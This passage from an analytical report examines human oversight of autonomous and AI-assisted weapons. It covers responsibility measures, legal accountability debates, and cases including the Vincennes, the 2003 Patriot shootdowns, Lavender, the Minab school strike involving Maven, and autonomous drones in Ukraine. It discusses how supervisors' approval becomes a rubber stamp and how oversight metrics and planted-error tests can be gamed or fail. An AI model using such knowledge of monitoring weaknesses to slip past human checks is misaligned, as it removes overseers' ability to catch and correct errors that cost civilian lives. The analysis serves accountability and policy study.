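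*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) develops two further measures for a single past event. The first concerns the person's beliefs and compares the probabilities a rational person would have assigned using all the available information with those based on the machine's information alone and on the person's own information alone. The human share is 0 if the machine's information alone would have led to the same beliefs, and 1 if the person's own information alone would have done so.

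Their other measure concerns how reasonable the action was. If U(x) is the expected value of what the person did and U(x*) that of the best available action, given what the person knew, then

reasonableness = e^(U(x) − U(x*))

The best action scores 1, and an action that is one unit worse scores 0.37. This is closer to what an inquiry has to establish, because an operator who approved a wrong attack on convincing evidence could still score 1. But someone has to assign values to a missed rocket and a lost helicopter, and the score depends on the units they use. If analysts express the same values in units a tenth of the size, the action that scored 0.37 scores less than 0.0001. The score is therefore useful for ranking actions within one agreed scale, but it would be a poor threshold for discipline.

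Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt that the accused caused the harm, while civil courts usually need only a balance of probabilities. Some civil courts also divide damages among parties according to their contributions, which is the practice Douer and Meyer's shares fit best. A war crimes trial would also consider the accused's intent and knowledge, which no measure of influence can establish.

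### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for a failure and so protects the system and the organisation behind it, as the front of a car crumples to protect the people inside. Elish found this pattern in aviation, where automated systems took over more of the flying but responsibility stayed with the pilot, and blame after accidents fell on the nearest human operator.

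*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) looked for the same pattern at an Israeli dairy with 30 milk tanks. When a sensor reports that a tank is empty, the control-room operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, a sensor fails and reports a full tank as empty, and the operator ruins the milk. Based on the plant's figures, about 144 alerts a day are true, and any given alert is 99.975% likely to be right.

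Operators thought they could tell from memory whether a tank was empty about 90% of the time. Even when an operator believes a tank is full, an alert that it is empty is right 99.8% of the time. Walking over to check costs about 750 shekels in lost production, and flushing a full tank costs about 5,040. The best policy is therefore to obey every alert, which gives the operator a calculated responsibility of zero.

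The researchers described such an accident to five people at the plant. The control-room operator thought the operator in the story had acted mostly correctly and bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor held the operator fully responsible, and the quality manager, the finance chief and a production worker gave similar answers. Some of them pointed out that the operator could have called the shift supervisor, who had filled that tank half an hour earlier. The calculation doesn't include that option. But even if the call always gave the right answer, it would have saved little more than one shekel per alert on average, so a rule to call every time would look wasteful on any day without an accident.

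Five people in one dairy are too few to show how common such judgements are. Larger studies of blame have reached different results. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* summarises research in which participants mainly blamed the driver, even though they recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash. *Who’s to Blame?*, by Meier, Wylie and Laham, reports three studies with 628 participants, using stories about driving, medicine and military decisions. In these studies, by contrast, people blamed whichever agent had broken a norm, human or machine, and blaming one more meant blaming the other less.

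Both results could apply to a weapon supervisor. An order to check every target creates a norm, and a supervisor who approves a wrong target visibly breaks it, even if nobody could have checked every target in the time allowed. People might then blame the supervisor without being generally prejudiced against humans. If so, when an army adds an approval step without allowing time for the checks, the supervisor may be blamed for the resulting errors.

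### Heller and Bo on accountability gaps

Critics of autonomous weapons often warn of an accountability gap, in which a weapon does something that would be a war crime if anyone had intended it, but no human is criminally responsible. The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller replied in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that such gaps count against these weapons only if they are larger than the gaps that already exist with human soldiers.

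Heller argues that the law treats errors by soldiers and by autonomous weapons alike. A soldier who destroys an ambulance in the honest belief that it is an enemy tank has not committed a war crime, even if the belief was grossly negligent. Neither has someone who launches a missile at a depot just before dozens of civilians unexpectedly arrive. If an autonomous weapon makes an error that nobody foresaw, nobody is criminally responsible for that either. For Heller, what matters is whether humans or machines make such errors more often, and he expects machines to end up doing better.

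Heller also doubts that the large number of people behind an autonomous weapon makes it harder to find a culprit. Suppose that a weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of policemen. Even if the officer who activated it didn't know about this weakness, the programmer who tested its object recognition may have known and could be guilty of aiding and abetting. Involving more people raises the chance that one of them had the necessary knowledge.

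In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Marta Bo (2025) rejects the comparison between humans and machines on which this argument rests, because people and software increasingly select targets together. A programmer's assumption can lead to a wrong recommendation, which a hurried analyst then accepts, and it makes little sense to attribute that error to the human or the machine alone. The comparison also can't be tested at present, because there are no adequate statistics on how often human targeting goes wrong.

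Bo accepts that the law already leaves many mistakes unpunished but denies that this is inevitable. Bo argues that the word "mistake" can hide failures that run through a whole targeting process, in which everyone can believe that someone else was at fault. Bo expects criminal law to pay more attention to omissions, such as failing to supervise a weapon or stop it, and to whether the accused could have foreseen the risk. These predictions were untested when Bo wrote, because no court had tried anyone for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or AI targeting system.

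Heller has the stronger argument about present criminal law, since an honest mistake is a defence whether or not a machine contributed to it. But Heller's comparison does not quite fit a supervisor with three seconds to decide. A soldier's mistake about an ambulance may surprise everyone. If tests have shown that supervisors miss most wrong recommendations in three seconds, further misses are predictable, although nobody knows which attacks they will affect. It then makes more sense to investigate whoever chose the three-second window than the supervisor who had to work within it.

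Bo's emphasis on omissions risks misplaced blame, because the person whose job is to stop the weapon is the easiest to accuse of failing to stop it. Bo warns that courts may wrongly hold operators responsible. A prosecutor would need to show that the supervisor had a real opportunity to intervene, which again depends on whether the decision window was long enough for the supervisor to act.

Commanders can be responsible for failing to prevent or punish a subordinate's crime, or for their own acts. Heller explains that the first kind of responsibility requires a crime by a human subordinate. An operator's honest mistake is not a crime, and a machine is not a subordinate. Under the second kind, a commander who activates a weapon knowing that a war crime is virtually certain to follow can be directly responsible, and under customary law awareness of the risk is sometimes enough. Test results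 on short windows could become evidence of what a commander knew, although knowing that accidents will happen is very different from intending to attack civilians.

A state can be responsible for an attack even if no individual is criminally liable. How influence was divided between operator and software matters much less to the state's responsibility, because the state employed the operator, fielded the software and decided how much time the operator would have.

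People can be morally responsible for harm even when they aren't criminally liable. Miller (2025), in *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*, argues that politicians and commanders who deploy a weapon they know, or should know, is unpredictable are morally responsible for the resulting harm. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility. Miller therefore sees no gap in moral responsibility, though there may be one in law. Armed forces can write such shared duties into people's roles in advance, so that a failure has institutional consequences even if it isn't a crime.

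### Measuring oversight in practice

To know whether its supervisors are really supervising, a force needs measures it can collect routinely. Banks have a similar problem with AI agents that carry out tasks subject to human approval. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes using logs to judge whether that approval is real. It counts as real if reviewers take time and sometimes edit or reject what the agent proposes. If they accept everything by reflex, the system is classified at a higher level of autonomy, regardless of its settings. The paper is a working draft without test results, but militaries could collect the same data.

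Response latency can show that an operator did not judge a target, if the approval came faster than anyone could read the display. A longer delay shows much less, since the operator may have been thinking, attending to another target or distracted. The most useful information is how latency varies between targets, which an average hides. One operator might take six seconds over every target, while another takes two seconds over the easy 80% and 22 seconds over the doubtful 20%. Both average six seconds, but only the second is clearly responding to the difficulty of the case. A compulsory five-second delay would remove suspiciously quick approvals from the log without making operators examine targets more carefully.

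**The rejection rate** means little without knowing how often the machine is wrong. If it errs on average once in 100 recommendations, a run of 50 has a 60% chance of containing no errors, so a supervisor who approved all 50 may have checked each one carefully. A high rejection rate can result from good judgement, distrust of the machine or, under approval control, missed deadlines. If commanders set a quota for rejections, supervisors can meet it by rejecting recommendations at random. Reviewing a sample of both approved and rejected recommendations afterwards would show whether supervisors rejected the right ones, provided that the reviewers can find out what the targets were.

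Planted errors test a supervisor's understanding more directly. Hsu and colleagues suggest occasionally inserting wrong proposals, intercepting any that the supervisor approves, and counting how many the supervisor catches. The counts are small, so they need careful interpretation. A supervisor who catches only 74% of errors over the long run will still catch ten out of ten about one time in twenty.

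Frequent tests also change the behaviour they measure. In the drift-diffusion illustration, a supervisor who expected 95% of objects to be hostile recognised 32% of harmless ones after four seconds. If planted cases lower that expectation to 80%, the supervisor recognises 62%, so the test would make ordinary supervision look almost twice as good as it is. Planted cases that are easy to recognise also overstate the supervisor's performance. On a live weapon, an operator may also dismiss a real alert as another test, or the mechanism for intercepting an approved planted case may fail. Simulators avoid both dangers, but people may be more alert in them than at the end of a night shift.

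Investigators can reconstruct a decision from records of what the supervisor saw. A useful record would include the display at the time, the software version and its thresholds, the times when the alert appeared and the decision window closed, and the number of other targets waiting. It should also show whether the supervisor deliberately refused or simply did not respond. Even then, the supervisor may not have noticed an item on the screen. Eye-tracking can show where the supervisor looked but not what the supervisor understood, and hindsight may strongly influence an explanation given after the attack.

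A record that is detailed in only some places can also mislead. The console may log the operator's button press to the millisecond, while the commander's decision to shorten the window is recorded only in an old email, or not at all. Investigators who rely on the console log will find the operator first and may stop there. A dated record of who set the window, who chose the thresholds and what tests they had seen would let investigators trace the outcome back to those earlier decisions.

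## What accidents and wars show about supervision at speed

Inquiries into mistaken attacks offer evidence that no laboratory can, because the crews were in real danger and their decisions killed people. But the inquiries cannot isolate the effect of time pressure, because other conditions were not held constant. A crew with three minutes to decide also had a particular display, training and orders, any of which may have mattered more than the short time available.

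### The *Stark* and the *Vincennes*

On 17 May 1987, during the Iran–Iraq War, an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the frigate USS *Stark* in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The US Navy's inquiry, under Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, found that the crew had known about the aircraft for many minutes but had not treated it as a threat. Iraqi jets often flew there and had not attacked American ships. The ship's Phalanx gun, which can fire automatically, was on standby. The crew realised that missiles were coming only when a lookout saw the first one, seconds before it hit.

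The crew had minutes to prepare the ship's defences but only seconds to use them. Automatic fire might have helped, but someone would have had to switch it on while the aircraft still looked harmless. Even then, the gun might have failed. The superstructure blocked part of its view towards the bow, so the crew might have had to turn the ship first.

After the attack, the Navy stressed to its captains that they could fire on a threatening aircraft without waiting for it to attack. Fourteen months later, on 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on its way to Dubai, and killed all 290 people aboard. The airliner had taken off about seven minutes earlier from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. According to the Navy's inquiry under Rear Admiral William Fogarty (1988), the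 captain, Will Rogers, had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

Aegis, the ship's radar and combat system, correctly recorded an aircraft climbing through about 12,000 feet and sending a civilian transponder code. But crew members told Rogers that it was descending towards the ship and gaining speed, and one reported a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The ship's radio warnings went unanswered, and Rogers authorised the launch.

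Several things besides the shortage of time contributed to the mistake. The large screens in front of Rogers did not show altitude, so a crew member had to compare successive figures on a small display to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. The operator who checked the transponder had probably left the query pointed at the airport, where it could pick up a military aircraft on the ground. Someone looked for the flight in a timetable and missed it. Fogarty's team also thought that stress and an early report of an F-14 had led the crew to unknowingly distort what they read. The drift-diffusion model predicts something similar for a hurried person with a strong expectation.

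The captain of a nearby frigate, USS *Sides*, followed the same aircraft for much of the same time and judged it no threat. The comparison is imperfect because he wasn't fighting gunboats, but it still makes time pressure alone a poor explanation for the shootdown. More time would have given the *Vincennes* crew more chances to notice that the aircraft was climbing, but a display with an up or down arrow might have shown them that in a second.

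The crew of the *Vincennes* would have done better to rely on Aegis's measurements, even though the incident is often used as a warning about automation. Still, an automatic mode would not necessarily have spared the airliner, because it would have needed a rule to replace the crew's interpretation of those measurements. A rule to fire at any unidentified aircraft approaching from Iran could have destroyed the Airbus even if every measurement was correct.

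### Patriot batteries in 2003

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both airmen. The battery's software had wrongly classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They queried the jet's identification system, got no reply and fired.

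The British board of inquiry thought that if the crew had held fire, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. Few other official inquiries have concluded so directly that more time might have prevented a death. But a crew who believe a missile is heading for their own radar are likely to see waiting as the most dangerous option.

The board also found causes from well before that minute. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were much too broad for the weapons Iraq was likely to have. Some of the battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew couldn't see the wider air picture. The jet's identification system had probably failed. The crew had trained mainly to recognise threats in general, with little practice at handling false alarms.

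On 2 April 2003, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Patriot software had reported a ballistic missile. In *Army of None*, Scharre writes that a command post ordered launchers to be made ready as a precaution, without realising that the battery was in automatic mode, so the missiles launched as soon as they were ready. If that account is right, the officers thought the missiles would launch only with their approval, when in fact they would launch unless someone stopped them. More time would have helped only if somebody had used it to check the mode.

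In another incident that March, an American F-16 pilot received a warning that a radar had locked on to the aircraft, and fired at the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery. Nobody was hurt. The pilot had also trusted an automated warning under the threat of attack.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for the US Army for decades, puts much of the blame on how the Army prepared its crews. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he writes that tests had revealed the classification errors before the war, but the Army did not fully fix them or teach crews to deal with them. Crews practised fixed drills and learned to trust the software. Hawley concludes that people are bad at watching a mostly reliable machine for rare mistakes, and that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

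A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reached a similar verdict in 2005 and recommended giving operators more control. It also credited Patriot with intercepting all nine ballistic missiles it engaged. Since Patriot also destroyed two friendly jets, 18% of its engagements were wrong, which is the figure an officer needs when deciding how far to trust its alarms. A pilot deciding whether to fly past a battery needs the rate per sortie instead. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties in an area with some 60 Patriot units, so the batteries shot down a friendly aircraft about once in 20,000 sorties.

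### Automated defences that worked

The case for automatic fire is clearest when no person could decide in time. US officials told CNN that in January 2024 a Houthi missile came within about a mile of the destroyer USS *Gravely* in the Red Sea before the ship's Phalanx gun shot it down. At 300 metres per second, a missile covers a mile in just over five seconds. The *Stark* also had a Phalanx, but it was on standby.

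The Phalanx has also hit a friendly ship. In February 1991, during an Iraqi missile attack, the battleship USS *Missouri* released chaff, strips of metal that confuse a missile's radar. The Phalanx on the nearby USS *Jarrett*, which was in automatic mode, fired at the chaff, and a few rounds struck the *Missouri*. Nobody died, and the mistake did little harm by the standards of air defence, partly because a Phalanx reaches only a mile or so and fires small rounds.

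Ukraine now uses a similar arrangement against Russian drones. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* describes the Octopus interceptor, which can find and destroy drones in flight without a person approving each intercept, and argues that requiring approval during a mass attack could lead to more deaths than it prevented. The article gives no figures for intercepts or mistakes to support this claim. The claim is plausible, though, because nobody is aboard the target and a mistaken intercept will usually destroy only a friendly drone. The Patriot batteries in 2003, by contrast, operated in the same airspace as thousands of crewed aircraft.

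Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that Aegis and Patriot ran on fixed rules, so engineers could trace their failures. This helped the inquiries. Because Aegis recorded the airliner's altitude, Fogarty's team could show that the crew had reported it wrongly. Investigators may find it harder to explain why software trained on data gave a particular answer, but they could still compare the answer with the sensor record if the military kept one.

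### Twenty-second reviews in Gaza

Lavender, the Israeli software that reportedly nominated up to 37,000 people in Gaza as targets, cannot fire weapons itself. Faris classes it as a targeting system that needs human authorisation, so the question is how much people checked before they authorised a strike.

Most of the public evidence comes from the journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers for the magazines +972 and Local Call in April 2024. They said that the software scored people on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Staff checked several hundred of its nominations by hand and found about 90% of them correct, and the army then approved wide use of the lists. After that, the officers said, reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that he was a man. One officer said he added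 nothing but a stamp of approval.

That check could catch only women listed by mistake, since the armed groups had no women in their ranks. But Abraham's sources said the software also flagged police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, and people who shared a militant's name or had inherited his phone. Most of the men among them would pass the check. If the 10% error rate held for all 37,000 nominations, about 3,700 would be wrong, though nobody outside the army knows how many of these people it attacked.

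The Israeli military disputes this account. It told the *Guardian* that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that analysts must independently examine whether each target meets the conditions in international law and the army's directives.

Both accounts may be partly true, since an army can require an independent examination and still have reviewers who skip it under pressure. Six anonymous officers can show that 20-second reviews happened where they worked, but not how common such reviews were across the army. Logs of how long each file stayed open and which intelligence the reviewer consulted would settle much of the dispute, but the army has not published any.

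The officers described commanders pressing for more targets, and strikes on people at home at night, sometimes long after a reviewer had approved the name. If their account is right, enemy missiles did not force the reviewers to work quickly, and a longer review might not have delayed those strikes.

Items flagged by Ukraine's Avengers software, which looks for enemy equipment in drone and camera footage, could also be reviewed hurriedly. The Cipher Brief reports that the software flags up to 12,000 items a week, which people then validate. Fewer than two full-time reviewers could check that many at 20 seconds each (67 hours a week), but ten-minute reviews would require 50. The article warns of rubber-stamping but does not report how long Ukrainian reviewers take or how often they reject an item. Many of the items are probably vehicles near the front, for which a quick look may be enough.

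### AI-assisted targeting in the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The White House said that US forces had struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). The Pentagon relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines radar signals, satellite pictures and other intelligence on one screen, proposes targets, and suggests which unit and weapon should attack them. According to The Decoder, Maven suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day with the help of Anthropic's AI model Claude.

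These figures show a high tempo but are weak evidence about review times, because the Pentagon has not disclosed how many people checked the targets or how long they took. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said the tools sifted data in seconds so that leaders could make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Officials said people reviewed every target before a strike.

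On the first day, US cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, while other reports give totals around 170. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval base of the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's armed forces.

The error was years old by the time Maven handled it. An analysis of satellite pictures in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that a wall had separated the school from the base since 2015, and that separate entrances followed soon afterwards. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting, adds that pictures from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. In 2019 a US analyst noticed the change and recorded it in a tool that was not linked to the main target database. The Decoder reports that staff reviewed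 the site several times without updating the database, and that they used seven-year-old pictures. Just Security describes the preliminary finding as a targeting error due to outdated coding by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

Early reports suggested that software was not to blame for the school strike. Officials told the *New York Times* in March that new technology was unlikely to be the cause. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former military officials who said that the compound would have been on a list of targets planned long in advance. Reviewers would normally have looked at it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they saw something odd, they could have asked for a pixel-by-pixel software comparison of old and new images, but nobody has established whether they did.

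Later reports described a larger role for Maven. According to 凤凰网, Pentagon investigators had by September listed excessive reliance on AI among the causes, along with poor intelligence and old images. Some staff at Central Command, the headquarters running the war, had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in it. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation whose sources said that Maven had included the site among its recommendations and that some staff trusted those recommendations too much. The Pentagon has not published the inquiry, so all of this comes from anonymous officials.

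The evidence that haste caused the strike is weak. Bloomberg's sources said that Maven had cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes, and people working that fast have less chance to question a picture. But a reviewer who had two days and the same database would still have seen the target listed as a military site. Extra time could help only if the reviewer used it to check a second source, such as a recent picture. Albergotti notes that even a web search could have revealed the school.

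The evidence of misplaced reliance is stronger. It concerns what psychologists call an omission error, in which people miss a problem because the system didn't warn them about it. If Central Command's staff thought Maven would catch stale data while Palantir thought the military would, nobody was checking. These reports fit an objection raised by Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, to separating "human error" from the systems used in targeting, because those systems shape how people process intelligence. This doesn't mean the software malfunctioned, and there is no public finding that it misread a picture of the school.

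People had also removed other safeguards. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that the Trump administration lowered the level of authority needed for lethal force and, in 2025, ended a Pentagon programme that had called for mapping civilians before an attack. Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian deaths over the previous year. Bloomberg reported that no civilian-harm specialists assessed the Minab site, and connected their absence to staff cuts. Such specialists might have found the school whatever the pace of operations.

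Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to check intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Software may well compare thousands of old and new pictures better than tired analysts do. But the staff may repeat the mistake if they again assume that the software will find every outdated record. No results of the new checks are public.

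### Drones without a link in Ukraine

In the Ukrainian cases, the people who launched the weapons had no chance to make decisions after launch. The first case was a 2024 trial near Chasiv Yar, in which about ten drones took part and at least two soldiers died. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company, told *New Scientist* in 2026 that his aircraft had gone to the front in what he called "Terminator Mode". AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes him as saying that there was "no connection to the drone at all" and no video, and that the drones would kill everything they saw in the chosen area. He said his company had not repeated the trial.

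If Kokhanovskyy's account is accurate, the drones were fully autonomous weapons, because people chose the area, the moment and the mode but had no control after that. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats the account as unconfirmed. A manufacturer has an interest in advertising what its drones can do, and drones that send back no pictures leave little evidence of what they attacked. A surrendering soldier or a medic in the area would have depended on the software to recognise and spare them, and Kokhanovskyy's description does not suggest that it made such exceptions.

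The second case is better documented. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The *New York Times* reported in August that an experimental AI system had guided it. The evidence, set out in Meduza's *NYT* (2026), comes from Ukrainian officials and experts who examined wreckage. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed the three flew in a group of about six, none of which sent radio signals. The drones contained small Nvidia computers, which are not sold in Russia but are available on the resale market, as Ruberry (2026) notes in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*.

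The investigators believe that operators programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station and pick its final target there from the kinds of object it had learned to recognise, such as propane tanks. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, adds that the drone failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. The software apparently did not choose three people to kill, so some headlines are misleading. It may have chosen a tank correctly and flown badly, or it may have hit the building before choosing a target.

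The drone also may not count as autonomous under the US definition. If "the tanks at this petrol station" is a specific group that an operator selected, the drone was arguably semi-autonomous, while one told to find any propane tank in the city would not be. Either way, nobody could call it back. A person watching through its camera might have seen the people and steered it away, as the F-15E crew did over Serbia.

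The drone's computer was not encrypted. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports that investigators could read its object-recognition code, and Meduza reports that they could view the stored terrain images it used to stay on course. They could therefore reconstruct part of the decision, including what kinds of target the drone was meant to attack, without help from the Russian military. They could not learn from the code who had launched the drone or what that person knew about the station. Meduza also notes that the *New York Times* showed wreckage of two similar drones, but not of the one that killed the three people.

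### Who was held to account

The consequences for the people involved depended little on how much time they had had.

| Case | Who made the last human decision | Known consequences |
|---|---|---|
| *Stark*, 1987 | Officers who left the defences inactive | The captain and a senior watch officer received reprimands and left the Navy |
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | The captain | No punishment for the captain; the US later paid the victims' families |
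| Patriot, 2003 | Battery crews and a command post | No publicly known punishment |
| Lavender | Officers who approved nominations | No publicly known prosecution |
| Minab, 2026 | Not publicly known | No published findings by late October 2026 |
| Chasiv Yar, 2024 | Whoever launched the drones | None known; the dead were enemy soldiers |
| Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | Whoever programmed and launched the drone | Nobody publicly identified |

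The Navy punished the *Stark*'s officers for failing to defend their ship but did not punish Rogers for shooting down an airliner. It treated them differently because the *Stark*'s officers had neglected precautions they had time to take, while Rogers had acted on false reports from his crew. Even so, other captains could conclude that firing too late would hurt their careers more than firing too early, which would make them more likely to approve an attack when rushed.

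The payment for Flight 655 is an example of state responsibility without individual guilt. In 1996, almost eight years after the shootdown, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without admitting legal liability. The families did not have to prove what any officer had intended.

Ray Ramos's account of a friendly-fire incident in Afghanistan is a useful comparison because no automated weapon was involved. In August 2009, Ramos was leading a US Army Ranger platoon 20 hours into a battle when snipers and machine-gunners reported enemy movement, and intercepted radio calls suggested that the enemy was closing in. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong position and wounded two Rangers. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls telling the commander at once that it was "my decision and my responsibility". Human judgement did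 not prevent the error, but it took only one radio call to establish who was accountable. The chain of accountability was also short, with one officer who knew everyone whose report had contributed.

At Minab the chain is much longer, and parts of it are still hidden. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* notes that the Pentagon had not accepted responsibility five months after the strike, although, according to 凤凰网, some of its officials knew within hours that the US was to blame. Egypt Independent reports that by early July nobody had ordered the broader intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike, though a separate investigation was interviewing service members. Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to delay publication until after the November elections. This delay has nothing to do with the speed of weapons, and even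 a complete record is of no use to the public if the institution holding it does not release it.

The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. This is hard to reconcile with Heller's point that an honest mistake about a target is not a crime. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* offers a way to reconcile them by arguing that a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence that people intended an unlawful attack or consciously accepted the risk. That argument would be strongest against someone who knew the records were out of date, and weaker against a reviewer who saw only an entry for a naval base. Investigators would need to establish what each person had seen.

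Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended the three deaths in Zaporizhzhia, since the operators had selected "a target category, not a victim". But according to the reports, people had also sent the drone to a particular petrol station in a city. A court could ask whether that station was a lawful target, and what precautions the commander took, without establishing what the software did in the last seconds. A drone released over a whole district with only a category to look for would be a harder case.

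### What published cases leave out

Supervision failed in every accident described here, because a wrong recommendation that somebody refuses doesn't become an accident. Suppose two units each receive 10,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong. Supervisors in one unit catch 95 of the wrong ones, and those in the other catch 20. If journalists learn of three mistaken attacks by each unit, the reports on both will look the same, with a person approving a wrong target every time. The units differ in how many wrong recommendations they refused, a number armed forces rarely publish.

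The same gap affects arguments for automation. When an automatic gun destroys a missile, nobody finds out whether a human operator would have destroyed it too. When a person hesitates and a missile gets through, investigators can blame the hesitation, but they do not see the occasions when hesitating saved an airliner.

The public cases are also only those that outsiders could discover, so they may not represent all mistaken attacks. Evidence from Minab included satellite pictures, missile fragments and a list of dead children, while investigators at Zaporizhzhia had unencrypted data in the wreckage. Airwars describes a less visible example from February 2024, when Central Command's chief technology officer said that Maven's algorithms had helped to identify targets for US air strikes. It was the first such public statement about particular strikes. Local reports put civilian deaths at up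 to three, and the Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty in a review that it released quietly. Nobody could have counted the case as evidence about AI if no official had mentioned Maven.

Without the missing numbers, no one can calculate an error rate for the Iran war either. The White House said that all 13,000 targets were legitimate, while reporters documented damage to civilian buildings. Dividing the known mistakes by 13,000 would leave out any mistakes in places reporters couldn't reach. Comparing the rate with that of an older war would require the same count for that war, and still wouldn't separate Maven's effects from those of looser rules and fewer specialists.

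Supervision can also fail without causing harm. If an operator approves a hundred correct recommendations without looking at the screen, every attack hits a proper target and no inquiry follows. If the two jets had flown a different route home in 2003, the public would not have learned how the Patriot crews were trained.

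## Rules and designs meant to keep supervision effective at speed

In March 2026, after the strike on the Minab school, US senators wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask about civilian casualties in the Iran war. The next month, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed a law that would guarantee a human supervisor at least five seconds before a lethal attack. Other remedies have people make the important decisions before switching the weapon on, change what happens if the supervisor doesn't respond, or give each supervisor fewer cases to judge.

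### A five-second minimum

ARI's proposal would require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation of a lethal attack and the attack itself. A commander could waive the rule for a mission that needed it, but would have to notify Congress. Defences that must act without delay would be exempt. ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* gives the examples of active protection systems, which protect vehicles by destroying incoming rockets within milliseconds, and C-RAM. The minimum is meant for attacks on people, vehicles, ships and aircraft when a few seconds make no military difference.

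ARI describes a hypothetical officer on a destroyer whose software reports, with 94% confidence, that a fast attack boat is closing on an aircraft carrier. She has time to read the score, but not to ask whether the radio signal that the software matched to the boat comes from it. At 40 knots, the boat would cover about 100 metres in five seconds, so a five-second wait would do the defenders very little harm. The wait matters much more for a weapon with a short engagement cycle. If the machine takes five seconds per engagement and engagements follow one another, adding a five-second wait to each halves the rate. If it takes 110 seconds, the rate falls by about 4%.

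ARI bases the five-second minimum on Lu's driving study. It interprets the study as showing that people can't build even minimal awareness in under three seconds, and that extra time helps less after about seven. But in that study seven seconds was enough only for counting cars, and people's judgements of speed were still improving at 20 seconds. The study supports the claim that a second or two is too short, but it doesn't justify choosing five seconds over ten.

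ARI takes its upper limit from Bryant and Smith's checkpoint experiment, but the ten-second delay in that experiment was in the map of friendly soldiers, not in the decision. A supervisor who watches a live display for ten seconds before deciding has newer information by the end, so the experiment is not evidence against longer decision windows.

ARI's main example of too little time to decide is the Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado in 2003. ARI puts the time from detection to impact at less than ten seconds, while the British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide. If the inquiry is right, the crew had far more than the proposed minimum and still fired. A bigger problem is that ARI would exempt defences against incoming missiles from the minimum, and the battery's software had labelled the jet as an incoming missile. If the exemption depends on the software's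 label, the supervisor loses the guaranteed time whenever the software misclassifies an aircraft as a missile.

The five-second minimum also starts when a recommendation arrives, not when the supervisor begins reviewing it. If four recommendations arrive together, all four attacks could lawfully go ahead five seconds later, after the supervisor had spent an average of 1.25 seconds on each. A rule that covered only elapsed time would also let a weapon wait five seconds and then fire without an answer from the supervisor. ARI intends the rule to make human approval the norm, so a statute would have to require an answer as well as a delay.

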